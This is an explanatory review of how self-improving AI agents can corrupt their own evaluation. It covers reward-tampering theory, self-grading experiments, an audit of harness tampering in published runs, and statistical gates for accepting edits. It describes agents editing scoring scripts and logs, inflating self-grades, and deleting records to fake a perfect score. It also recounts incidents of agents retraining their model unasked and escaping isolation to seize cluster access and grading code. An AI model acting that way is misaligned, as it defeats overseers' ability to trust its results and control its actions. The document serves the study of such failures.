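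Other experiments also show that both a model's room to improve and its ability matter, but mid-strength models don't always gain the most. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Opus 4.8 gained twice as many points as the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, because even the stronger model had plenty of room to improve. RRSI's harness for Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite by only 3.4 points on Terminal-Bench, from 11.2% to 14.6%. Yet *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. Greater sensitivity need not mean larger gains, since a weak model may suffer more from a bad harness without gaining much from an improved one.

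The choice of proposer, the model that writes the updates, mattered much less. When Lin and colleagues kept the agents fixed and varied the proposer, the best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. The small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. In one case both wrote a skill with essentially the same steps, and either skill let the agent solve a task it had previously got only partly right. A company might therefore use a cheaper proposer and spend the savings on the model that does the work. But the proposers in this study could edit only skills, prompts and memories. Writing a new tool or changing the control flow is harder, and a small model may not do it as well.

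### From benchmark tasks to customers

The shop would struggle to reproduce the feedback that most of these searches relied on. Terminal-Bench checks each result with tests, while the shop's verifier recorded a success when the agent gave the wrong answer about the coffee machine. The experiment without correctness tests is closer to the shop's situation. In that experiment, evolving the harness lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, while five independent attempts raised it to 79.2%. An agent that judges its own work can build its mistakes into the harness, where they affect every later task.

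Pass rates also treat all failures alike, so a slow answer counts the same as a wrongly paid refund. The gate in *Self-Harness* compares totals, so it would accept an edit that fixed five tasks and broke four others. If those four were cases in which the agent had correctly refused a refund, the edit would raise the score but make the agent worse for the shop. Researchers have also seen some self-improving agents raise their scores by tampering with how the system measures them.

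*HarnessX* used a customer-service benchmark, τ³-Bench, in which the agent talks to a customer over many turns and must obey an explicit policy for a shop, an airline or a telephone company. It penalises an agent that gives in to a request the policy forbids, so a gain there would be more relevant to the appliance shop than a gain in fixing software. However, the policy stays the same during the test, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent handles a policy change, which is how the shop's original problem began.

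Nearly all the final scores outside the games come from a harness that was no longer being edited, as in the searches over memory code. They therefore provide little evidence about an agent that keeps editing itself while serving customers.

The shop could set aside last month's tickets, have staff check the correct outcomes, and test a new harness on them after the search is over. It would learn more about its own agent this way than from any of the benchmarks above. But the customers in those tickets were responding to the old agent, so if the new one asks for a receipt before it answers, the record doesn't contain the customer's reply.

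## Why an agent that can edit its own evaluation is a special case

If the shop's agent writes a bad retrieval rule or a faulty tool, a test on old tickets will probably catch it. If the agent changes the test, the score may rise without any real improvement, and the gate will keep the edit. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering, which means inappropriate influence by an agent on the process that produces its reward. In a self-improvement loop the reward is the evaluator's score, so tampering means raising the score by changing how the loop produces or records it, without doing the task better.

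An agent can edit its evaluator without tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues judge whether an edit is "inappropriate" by the conditions that designers rely on, such as the agent leaving the scoring code alone. An agent breaks no such condition when it fixes a bug in the scoring script at an engineer's request.

A score can also mislead when the evaluator works exactly as written. The shop could run into any of these problems:

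| Problem | What the agent does | Evaluator altered? | Better answers to the tested tickets? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Edits the scoring script to skip tickets on which the agent crashed | Yes | No | Scoring again with an untouched script |
| Exploiting a badly written test | Creates a return label for every ticket, because the verifier only checks that a label exists | No | No | A better test |
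| Honest overfitting | Adds a rule that suits the 200 old tickets, most of which concern Christmas gifts | No | Yes | New tickets |

A held-out test exposes overfitting but may miss tampering, because the altered script scores the new tickets too.

Scores alone often can't separate exploitation from honest failure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine them. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The benchmark counts this whole gap as "reward hacking", a broad term for scoring well in ways the designer did not intend. Some of it clearly was reward hacking, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. But an agent that tried and failed to make its features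 work together would produce the same gap. Tampering is easier to establish because it usually leaves a changed file or record.

### Judging a change by old goals or new ones

The theory of this problem predates language-model agents and concerns idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected value. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes such agents that can replace their utility function, the formula that gives each situation a value between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent earns reward for winning, but a bug in its text interface lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1 forever, whatever happens on the board.

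Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it values a future. Let uₖ be the utility function in force at step k, hₖ everything that has happened by the end of that step, and γ a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. What the paper calls a hedonistic agent judges each moment by the goals it would have then:

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

A realistic agent judges every moment by its present goals:

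u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

With γ at 0.9, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic agent reaches it by sending the command, no matter how badly it then plays. An agent that averaged a utility of 0.6 from chess would reach only 6, so sending the command is optimal.

The realistic agent also predicts how a new utility function would change its later moves. If its utility were fixed at 1, it would have no reason to play well, and it rates the resulting losses poorly by its current goals, so it doesn't send the command. The paper proves that an optimal agent of this kind changes itself only in ways that leave its actions just as good by its original goals. The Gödel machine is also this kind of agent, since it judges each rewrite by its current utility function.

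A third type, the ignorant agent, uses its present goals but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, even after a modification. It assigns the same value to sending the command as to not sending it, so it may ruin itself by accident.

The proof for realistic agents has limits. If the engineers gave the agent the wrong goals, it will resist attempts to correct those goals. The proof also covers only the utility function, so the agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. Finally, the proof assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that without that assumption, being able to self-modify is no longer harmless.

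### Designs that remove the incentive

Everitt and colleagues (2019) looked for designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. They used causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's actions, the state of the world, the reward function and the reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to its reward. For an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, which acts to maximise its total reward, such a path runs through the reward function. The agent may therefore have an incentive to tamper with that function, though the path doesn't prove that it will.

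The paper's example is a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing a user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1.

| Design | Reward function it maximises | What it does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Whichever is in force at each moment | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything | Tampers |
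| Current function, planning for later changes | Today's | Avoids the user and collects rocks | Protects a mistaken function |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Today's, as if it would govern all later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | Does not guard the function against accidents |
| Direct learning | The user's true wishes, estimated from the user's input | Visits a trusted user, then collects diamonds | Needs a correct model of how input reflects wishes |
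| Counterfactual | The one that would have resulted from a fixed, safe way of acting | Collects diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

The last four designs remove the harmful path in different ways. For example, an agent that always uses its current reward function gains nothing by changing its future one. These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

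None of this stops an agent from feeding false information to an intact reward function. In another grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera. In the shop, the agent could do the same by changing the record of staff decisions that the scoring script reads. One proposed remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world, since an agent that knows it has stuck up a picture doesn't believe it is seeing a real diamond. But the reward function would have to read those beliefs correctly, which would be difficult.

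Everitt and colleagues would rather remove the agent's incentive to tamper with its reward than isolate the reward process, because they expect capable agents to find ways around most barriers. Their designs are hard to apply to the shop's agent because they require an agent that calculates expected reward from an explicit function. A language model proposing an edit to a Python file may not do that.

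### Selection without intent

For agents built on language models, a simpler argument needs no assumption about what the model wants:

1. A self-improvement loop keeps edits that score well.
2. Some edits raise the score without improving the work.
3. If the agent can edit the evaluator or its records, such edits are available to it.
4. The loop can therefore favour these edits even if no model intends to cheat.

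The first premise holds for any gate that requires a higher score. It holds less strongly for the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which favours high scorers but doesn't require an improvement. Systems that keep every change neither favour tampering nor filter it out.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) provide evidence for the second premise. They set up three machine-learning tasks, such as classifying film reviews, and put the scoring code in a folder the agent could edit. A scripted attack on that code succeeded in all 120 runs with each of two models.

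Atinafu and Cohen also tested whether agents would make such edits when told simply to improve the score, with no mention of the evaluator. The agents tampered with the evaluation in half of the runs. When the researchers calculated the score from an untouched copy of the code outside the folder, no attempt succeeded. The rate of one half pools two kinds of agent and was the same for both models, so one kind may have tampered every time and the other never. The models were also small and old, and may have damaged the scoring code by accident, which makes the figure a poor guide to current models. Accidental damage still fits the argument, because an accidental edit that raises the score passes the gate as easily as a deliberate one.

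Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the shop agent's proposed edits are corrupt, meaning they inflate the score, and that the gate accepts all of these but only 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 20 corrupt edits and 98 others, so the corrupt share rises from 2% of proposals to 17% of accepted edits. After ten accepted edits, the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 84%. A lower rate of corrupt proposals or a good reviewer would change these results. An edit that locks the score at 100% does extra harm because no later version can score higher.

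The conclusion is therefore sound as a claim about what can happen. How often it happens depends on the proposer and on what other checks an edit must pass before it reaches the next version. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looks for such edits in published runs and likewise defines harness tampering by what changed in the code, not by what the model intended.

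The loop also resembles the hedonistic chess player. Let A be the current agent and E the current evaluator, and let A′ and E′ be the edited versions. If one edit can change both, the gate accepts it when

E′(A′) > E(A).

It judges the new version by the new standard. Scoring both versions with the old evaluator gives the realistic agent's comparison:

E(A′) > E(A).

The gate has the same drawback as the realistic agent. It does not reward correcting a bad evaluator, so a person has to make the correction.

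### Models that grade themselves

An agent doesn't need to edit a file to control its score if the loop asks it for one. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens then. ("Wireheading" is an older word for manipulating one's own reward signal, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate electrodes in their brains.) They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run had 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

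- **Control.** The model answers, and its reward is an external score.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its answer, but the reward is still the external score.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade is the reward.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the grade's control over the reward.

Africa and Ting first show that inflating the grade is the best strategy in the third condition. If honest work earns at most r < 1 per round and a top grade always earns 1, one round of honest work costs at least

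1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r.

This is always positive, so a model that maximises reward should give itself top marks every time.

On summaries, Llama's reward in the self-grading condition climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under external scoring. The average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 with self-grading and by 0.55 when the grade did not count. On film reviews, the gap with self-grading was smaller, at about 0.20. When the grade did not count, the gap was close to zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Mistral got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and cheat at the same time.

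The 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. "Accuracy" for summaries is ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. The comparison between the two conditions avoids most of this problem. Still, the experiment rewarded only high grades, so the rise in grades is unsurprising. It also trained the models' weights, whereas the shop's loop would change only the harness. The more useful finding for a company is that self-grading did far less damage when the grade had no consequences.

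### Models that aim at the score

The argument from selection doesn't depend on the agent intending anything, but newer models sometimes reason about how to satisfy a grader. In 2024, Denison and colleagues published an early study of language models modifying their reward code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites that study for the concern that a reward-seeking model may try to take control of the reward process directly.

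Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader wants. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about the grader's preferences. In one test, the model had promised to be honest with a supervisor but could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This behaviour isn't tampering, but an agent with the same disposition would probably propose edits that raise its own score more often than an agent that proposes them only by mistake.

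Since Denison and colleagues' study, researchers have also found tampering in a much larger experiment. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model of Claude Opus's class that was trained at large scale on many environments with exploitable flaws. The model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and in simulated security tests it broke out of its isolated environment and attacked other systems to steal an answer key. The developers intended the experiment to show what might happen without their usual efforts to prevent reward hacking, so the results don't describe their normal models.

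*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a smaller result that points the other way. A model learned to exploit flawed tests and sometimes found new exploits, but it did not become harmful more generally. It mostly sought reward where reward was fairly easy to get. That is reassuring about the model's character but much less so about the shop's loop, since a scoring script in an editable folder makes reward very easy to get.

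### Agents that edit only their memories

The obvious objection is that a memory-only agent has the same problem. Outside benchmarks, nobody supplies correct answers, so many agents grade their own experiences before storing them. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, argue that such an agent gives some of its mistakes high grades and then reuses them. They write a memory's influence as

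π(i) · τ(Qᵢ),

where π(i) is the chance of retrieving memory i, Qᵢ its stored grade, and τ how strongly the agent trusts a memory with that grade. An inflated grade can raise both factors. If retrieval ignores grades, as the shop's does, an inflated grade still matters when the model sees it beside the note and trusts the note more. The second effect follows directly from assuming that trust rises with the grade, so the formula doesn't show how large it is.

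Using a stronger model as the grader may not fix the grades. Asadolahi and colleagues found that better graders agreed more with the truth, but their errors still tended to match the original ones. In the shop, a second model reading the conversation about the coffee machine would see the same friendly, plausible answer and could easily approve it. The warehouse's refusal of the parcel is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how the answer sounds.

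The researchers tested this on BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. The agent got 52.4% right without memory, 54.0% with memories it had graded itself, and 56.9% when the researchers' method corrected those grades. Self-graded memories thus helped slightly, but less than memories with corrected grades.

Exploits can also persist in memory, without the agent needing permission to edit code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play sequences of ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the solution hidden where they could find it. The models kept their memory between games. Three of them cheated, often only after several games, and a model that had cheated once almost always did so again.

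Separating content from mechanism therefore doesn't protect evaluation. Even when the gate's evaluator never reads the agent's memory, a change to content can still distort what the agent learns from. For protecting evaluation, the important boundary is around the evidence used to decide which changes to keep.

Inside that boundary, editing the evaluator is still worse than misgrading a memory. Asadolahi and colleagues could see the harm self-grading did because the agent didn't control BIRD's official scoring. Similarly, the shop could let its agent grade every note it stores and still find the damage if staff checked a sample of tickets. If the agent could also edit the staff's verdicts, the shop wouldn't find the damage until the warehouse sent back more parcels.

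## Tampering found in self-improving agents

Several research teams have published records of the changes their self-improving agents made, so others can check whether any of those changes corrupted the evaluation. Wang, Zhang and Shao checked the records of four self-improving systems and one related research system for harness tampering. They found suspicious edits in all five, and in three of them most rounds of self-improvement contained at least one. The true rate of tampering is uncertain because a language model did the auditing, and it sometimes flags harmless code.

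### Five roles and seven obligations

Reward tampering concerns only the process that produces a score. Wang, Zhang and Shao extend the idea to the whole self-improvement loop and classify each edit in two ways. The first is by the role of the code it changes. The table lists the five roles with examples of tampering from the appliance shop, each beside a harmless edit to the same code.

| Role | Tampering | Harmless edit |
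|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | The test runner skips tickets about kitchen appliances | The runner processes several tickets at once |
| Scoring it | The script counts crashes as correct answers | The script treats "14 days" and "fourteen days" as the same answer |
| Selecting versions | The gate compares the new agent with an old, weak version | The gate prints a clearer error message |
| Recording results | The log leaves out rejected returns | The log stores rejected returns in a shorter format |
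| Passing on changes | The next version inherits the answers to the test tickets | The next version inherits a tool for reading order numbers |

The other is the obligation that the edit breaks, meaning something people rely on the harness to do. There are seven obligations. They include the following, in rough paraphrase:

- Authorisation: the agent changes only what it has permission to change.
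- Provenance: people can trace a result to the run that produced it.
- Completeness: nothing that should count is missing.
- Procedural integrity: each step happens as the procedure prescribes.
- Representational fidelity: scores and records match what happened.

An agent breaks completeness if it leaves rejected returns out of a log or makes a test runner skip awkward tickets, although the two edits affect different roles. Some breaches don't raise the score. The clearer error message in the table would break authorisation if the agent had no permission to edit the gate, but the agent would gain nothing from it. A count of harness tampering can therefore include edits that didn't inflate any scores.

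### How well models spot tampering

Wang, Zhang and Shao first tested the auditors on known cases. They inserted matched pairs of edits, one tampered and one benign, into real changes that self-improving agents had made to their harnesses. The matching makes it harder for an auditor to do well by flagging every edit that touches the evaluator.

In one task, the auditor only had to say whether a sample contained tampering. Claude Opus 5 was the most accurate, at 90.4%. A simple classifier based on the words in the code reached 56.2%, so a filter that searches for suspicious words would be of little use.

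In the other, harder task, the auditor had to point to the tampered lines. The next table shows results for three auditors. Recall is the share of inserted tampered edits that the auditor located, and the false-alarm rate is the share of inserted benign edits that it flagged.

| Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% |

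Training raised the small Qwen model's recall above 48.2%, but the trained model flagged four out of five harmless edits, so it could serve at most as a first screen before a more careful auditor. All the auditors were worse at identifying the role and the obligation than at detecting that something was wrong.

For the published runs, Wang, Zhang and Shao chose Luna, which cost about 3% as much as Sol on this task. They accepted that it would miss about a quarter of tampered edits like those in the test.

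### What the audit found in published runs

Two of the audited systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, let agents rewrite their own code. In ADAS, a fixed model writes new agents as programs. AFlow generates workflows automatically. ScientistOne, an automated-research system, doesn't evolve its harness, but its agents edit their workspaces and some shared settings. Luna examined each iteration (one round of change) in a single call. Each tampered edit that Luna reported is a finding, and an iteration with at least one finding counts as flagged.

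| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Prominent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Running (42% of findings) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Scoring (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Running (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Scoring (38%) |

Many of the tampering findings in Hyperagents probably concern the agents' own scoring code and records, because the official evaluator was fixed in the main experiments. The agents' programs could include their own scoring steps, and at least one agent kept a table of scores by version. Editing these could mislead an agent about its progress and steer its next proposals without changing its official score.

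The roles are the least certain part of the table because auditors often misjudge them. The percentages for AFlow and ScientistOne are based on only 21 and 17 findings, respectively.

The audit examined only code, so none of its findings shows that a model meant to cheat. In their paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents they produced. The audit flagged nearly two-thirds of that system's iterations, but this is compatible with their report because careless edits also count as findings.

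### How many findings could be false alarms

Luna's false-alarm rate of 6.3% applies to a single benign edit, while the audit's headline figures count whole iterations. An iteration with many edits gives the auditor many chances to make a mistake. Suppose an iteration contains 20 benign edits and no tampering, and Luna wrongly flags each edit with a probability of 6.3%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is

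1 − (1 − 0.063)²⁰ ≈ 0.73.

Luna would then flag about 73% of clean iterations, almost exactly the share it flagged for Hyperagents.

This calculation is an illustration, and each of its assumptions is open to question. The number 20 is invented, and what counts as one edit is unclear. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a single new feature for replacing text involved changes in seven places in one file and a new 65-line test file.

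The errors may not be independent either, because Luna processed each iteration in one call. A single mistake about the purpose of a change might lead it to flag several harmless edits at once. False alarms would then be concentrated in fewer iterations, and fewer than 73% of clean iterations would be flagged.

The 6.3% rate may also differ on real edits. Each benign edit in the test had a tampered version, so it probably looked more suspicious than an ordinary bug fix. That would make the rate too high for most code. But agents write messier changes than researchers building a test do, and an auditor may misread messy changes more often.

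The same formula can run in reverse. With no tampering at all, false alarms would produce the observed share of flagged iterations if each iteration contained about this many independent benign edits:

| System | Benign edits per iteration |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 5 |
| AFlow | 3 |

Most of these numbers are plausible for systems that write code, so we can't tell from the flagged shares alone how common tampering is. The ranking is also doubtful, because a system that changes more code per iteration would look worse even if its edits were equally sound.

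The ADAS result is the hardest to explain by chance. If false alarms were independent and averaged 1.12 per iteration, only a little over two-thirds of iterations would be flagged, but Luna flagged 84.6%. Either most ADAS iterations contained real tampering, or Luna repeatedly flagged the same kind of harmless code.

How much a single finding is worth depends on how common tampering is among all edits. If p is that share, the probability that a flagged edit is genuine is

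0.749p / [0.749p + 0.063(1 − p)].

If 5% of edits are tampered with, only 38% of the findings are genuine. That share rises to 75% if 20% of edits are tampered with. Both figures assume that Luna performs as well on real edits as on the inserted ones.

Wang, Zhang and Shao therefore checked a sample of Luna's findings on real runs by hand. This matters more than another test with inserted edits because it covers changes that agents made themselves. The check can show how many findings are correct, but not how many tampered edits Luna missed, since the sample contains only flagged code. The shares in the audit are still Luna's own counts, so they include its false alarms and omit the tampering it missed.

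### Early findings in the final agents

A corrupt edit does less harm if the system soon discards the version that contains it. To see whether this happens, Wang, Zhang and Shao used each system's own selection rule to identify the best agent at each iteration. They then traced that agent's ancestors and counted the findings still active in its line. They could not do this for ADAS because the published information was not enough to reconstruct its agents' ancestry.

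The final best agents had an average of 5.2 findings in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. ScientistOne averaged 1.0 and AFlow 0.3, and some of AFlow's final agents had no findings anywhere in their ancestry. In the first two systems, some findings entered during the first ten iterations and remained until the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The other systems ran for at most 20 iterations, so they had much less time to accumulate findings.

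These averages don't show that selection favours tampering. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's average rate, three iterations would introduce 3.5 findings, and the Hyperagents figure corresponds to five or six iterations. A best agent can easily have that many ancestors. To show that corrupt edits help a version win, one would have to compare the best agents' ancestors with the versions the search abandoned.

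False alarms also persist. If Luna wrongly flags a useful tool in the fifth iteration, later agents will probably keep the tool because it works, and the flag will stay with it. The results still suggest that these loops rarely clean up flagged code once it has entered a successful line of agents.

That is a problem if even a few of the findings are real. Suppose the third version of the shop's agent stops logging rejected returns. Every later version then learns from a log with no rejections in it, and engineers who compare version 40 with version 39 won't see the edit, because both versions contain it.

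### Three documented cases

Zhang and colleagues found one case in their own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine. In a side experiment, they used it to try to stop a model from pretending that it had used tools. One agent removed a record that the check relied on, despite instructions to leave it alone, and so got a perfect score without fixing the problem. The checking code was hidden from the agents, and the researchers report that such cases were more frequent when it was visible.

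*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study by the AI security company Irregular, describes a coding agent that retrained and replaced the model behind an application without being told to do either. The agent had only been given a routine maintenance task on the application. The same model also powered future copies of the agent.

The third case was much more serious. During cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation, broke into another company's systems and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI as saying that on July 19 five of the agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. The outside reviewers examined only July 7 to 13, according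 to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, so they did not independently check the events of July 19.

Only the first of these agents was part of a self-improvement loop like one the shop might run. Irregular's agent changed model weights instead of the harness, to fix the application and not to corrupt a test. OpenAI's agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks, not propose new versions of themselves. The cases are still relevant because in each one an agent with an ordinary goal changed something people had expected it to leave alone.

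### The access these agents had

In all three cases, the agents could run code and write to something beyond their own answer. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could write to the record that a program used to calculate the score. Irregular's agent could write to the model that other users and future agents would receive, and OpenAI's agents could write to the settings of their own evaluation.

The agents got this access in different ways. Zhang and colleagues let their agents edit the code that produced the record, because improving that code was part of the job. Irregular gave its agent the model's weights, training tools and a way to deploy a new model. Each of these permissions can be reasonable for a maintenance agent, but together they allowed a lasting change that nobody had approved. OpenAI's agents got access by exploiting security flaws, so a list of the permissions people had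 granted would not have revealed the danger.

People or programs that might have intervened were also absent when the tampering happened. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes without human approval. At OpenAI, the programs that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached the other company's systems.

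The shop's agent would have the first kind of access if it could edit its logging code and the scoring script read those logs. It could then raise its score without knowing how the script works, for example by tidying the log format in a way that drops the separate line for rejected returns. An engineer reading the edit might notice only the tidying.

### What remains unknown about ordinary use

This evidence doesn't show how often tampering occurs among agents at work in companies. The audit covers research runs whose developers chose to publish their records, and the agents in those runs were solving benchmark or research tasks, not serving customers. In the three cases, researchers either set up the situation deliberately or were testing the limits of what a model could do.

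In Irregular's experiments, agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application offered a clear fix. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when neither the task nor the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. A typical support agent that runs on another company's closed model can't retrain that model, though it may still have write access to its own logs or tests.

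OpenAI's agents worked with reduced safeguards on extremely difficult tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In a later test built around the same evaluation, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more, when it ran with the harness and system prompt of ordinary ChatGPT. This suggests that the normal product is much safer, but a relative reduction doesn't show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary work, where the tasks are also easier.

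The Darwin Gödel Machine's results may also not hold for current models, which are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the changes in its published runs. A stronger model should break fewer logs by accident, but it may also be better at finding ways around a test. OpenAI saw searches for hidden files and evaluation code become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July incident.

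To measure the rate of tampering in ordinary use, companies would have to keep their deployed agents' code changes, including rejected ones, and let people check a random sample. Because the sample would include changes an auditor hadn't flagged, it would also show how much tampering the auditor misses.

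## Testing a change before keeping it

A self-improving agent can accumulate useless edits even if nobody tampers with the evaluator, because a score on a limited number of tasks is partly luck. The most common test doesn't account for this luck and keeps a new version whenever its score is higher than the old one's.

Suppose two versions of the shop's agent each answer 70% of tickets correctly in the long run, and the gate scores each on 50 independent tickets. The difference in the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of

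√(2 × 50 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.6 tickets.

If an edit makes no difference, the old and new versions tie in about 9% of tests, and the new one wins half of the rest, or about 46% of all tests. The gate therefore keeps about nine of every 20 such edits. It also keeps some harmful edits, since a version with a true accuracy of 65% still beats the old one about 26% of the time.

The gate could instead save the current version's score and compare each new version with that. A lucky score is then hard to beat, so the gate keeps only about two of the 20 useless edits. But the saved score ends up being the highest of 21 scores, the original's and one for each edit, so on average the recorded accuracy rises from 70% to about 82%, although the agent's true accuracy hasn't changed.

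Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect in real loops. They let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting banking requests and solving school mathematics problems. They compared each loop's final score with its accuracy on 600 tasks it had never used. The loop's score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks in the gate, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

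The error in a measured improvement can be larger than the real improvement when the agent is already good, as a deployed agent usually is. Hu and Tang started GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, from the best program it had found earlier and gave it 16 validation tasks. The reported gains were 25 points on both question classification and banking requests, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

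### A test that can stop at any time

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares the common gate to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and believes whichever ones look significant. PACE replaces the comparison of scores with a betting game:

1. Run the current version and the new one on the same task. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the task.
2. Start with one unit of imaginary money. Each time the versions disagree, bet half the money that the new version is the one that got the task right.
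3. Keep the new version as soon as the money reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

If E is the money and w is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, each bet changes E to

E × (1 + λ(2w − 1)).

If λ, the share of the money bet each time, is 0.5, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of the disagreements, so each bet multiplies the money by at most 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, money that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore check after every task and stop early without raising its error rate. With an ordinary significance test, repeated checking raises the chance of a false positive.

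The drawback is that PACE misses small improvements. Eight wins in a row are enough for it to accept the new version, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but a single early loss raises the requirement to ten wins. If the two versions disagree on only seven of 50 tickets, PACE cannot accept the new one. Over a long test, the money tends to shrink unless the new version wins at least 63% of the disagreements.

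ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen2.5 models while a separate model proposed edits to their prompts. Decisions about which edits to keep were based on 40 tasks and checked on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the simple rule kept 3.4 edits per run, and 42% of them brought no gain on the separate tasks. PACE kept one edit per run, which removed the harmful instruction. Both rules ended with the same accuracy.

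In another experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. The simple rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and PACE kept fewer than one. But most of the useless edits did little damage. The smallest model lost about five points of accuracy, and the largest lost none. Each result comes from only three to five runs per model.

### An error budget for the whole run

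PACE limits the chance of a mistake to 5% for each edit. Over 20 useless edits with independent tests, the chance of keeping at least one can still reach 64%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance that a run ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. They call this limit δ and divide it among the tests. One of their schedules gives test number k an allowance of

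αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. With δ at 5%, the number of straight wins PACE's bet would need rises quickly from one allowance to the next, as the last column shows.

| Test | Allowed chance of error | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| PACE, every test | 5% | 8 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 10 |
| 5th | 0.17% | 16 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 19 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 23 |

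The order of the steps matters as much as the formula, so the gate must lock the candidate, the scoring rule and the allowance before it draws fresh tasks. It must also count tests that fail or stop early, and a restart doesn't refill the budget. The original Gödel machine required a proof, but this version requires only strong evidence that the new agent scores better than the current one on a stated measure.

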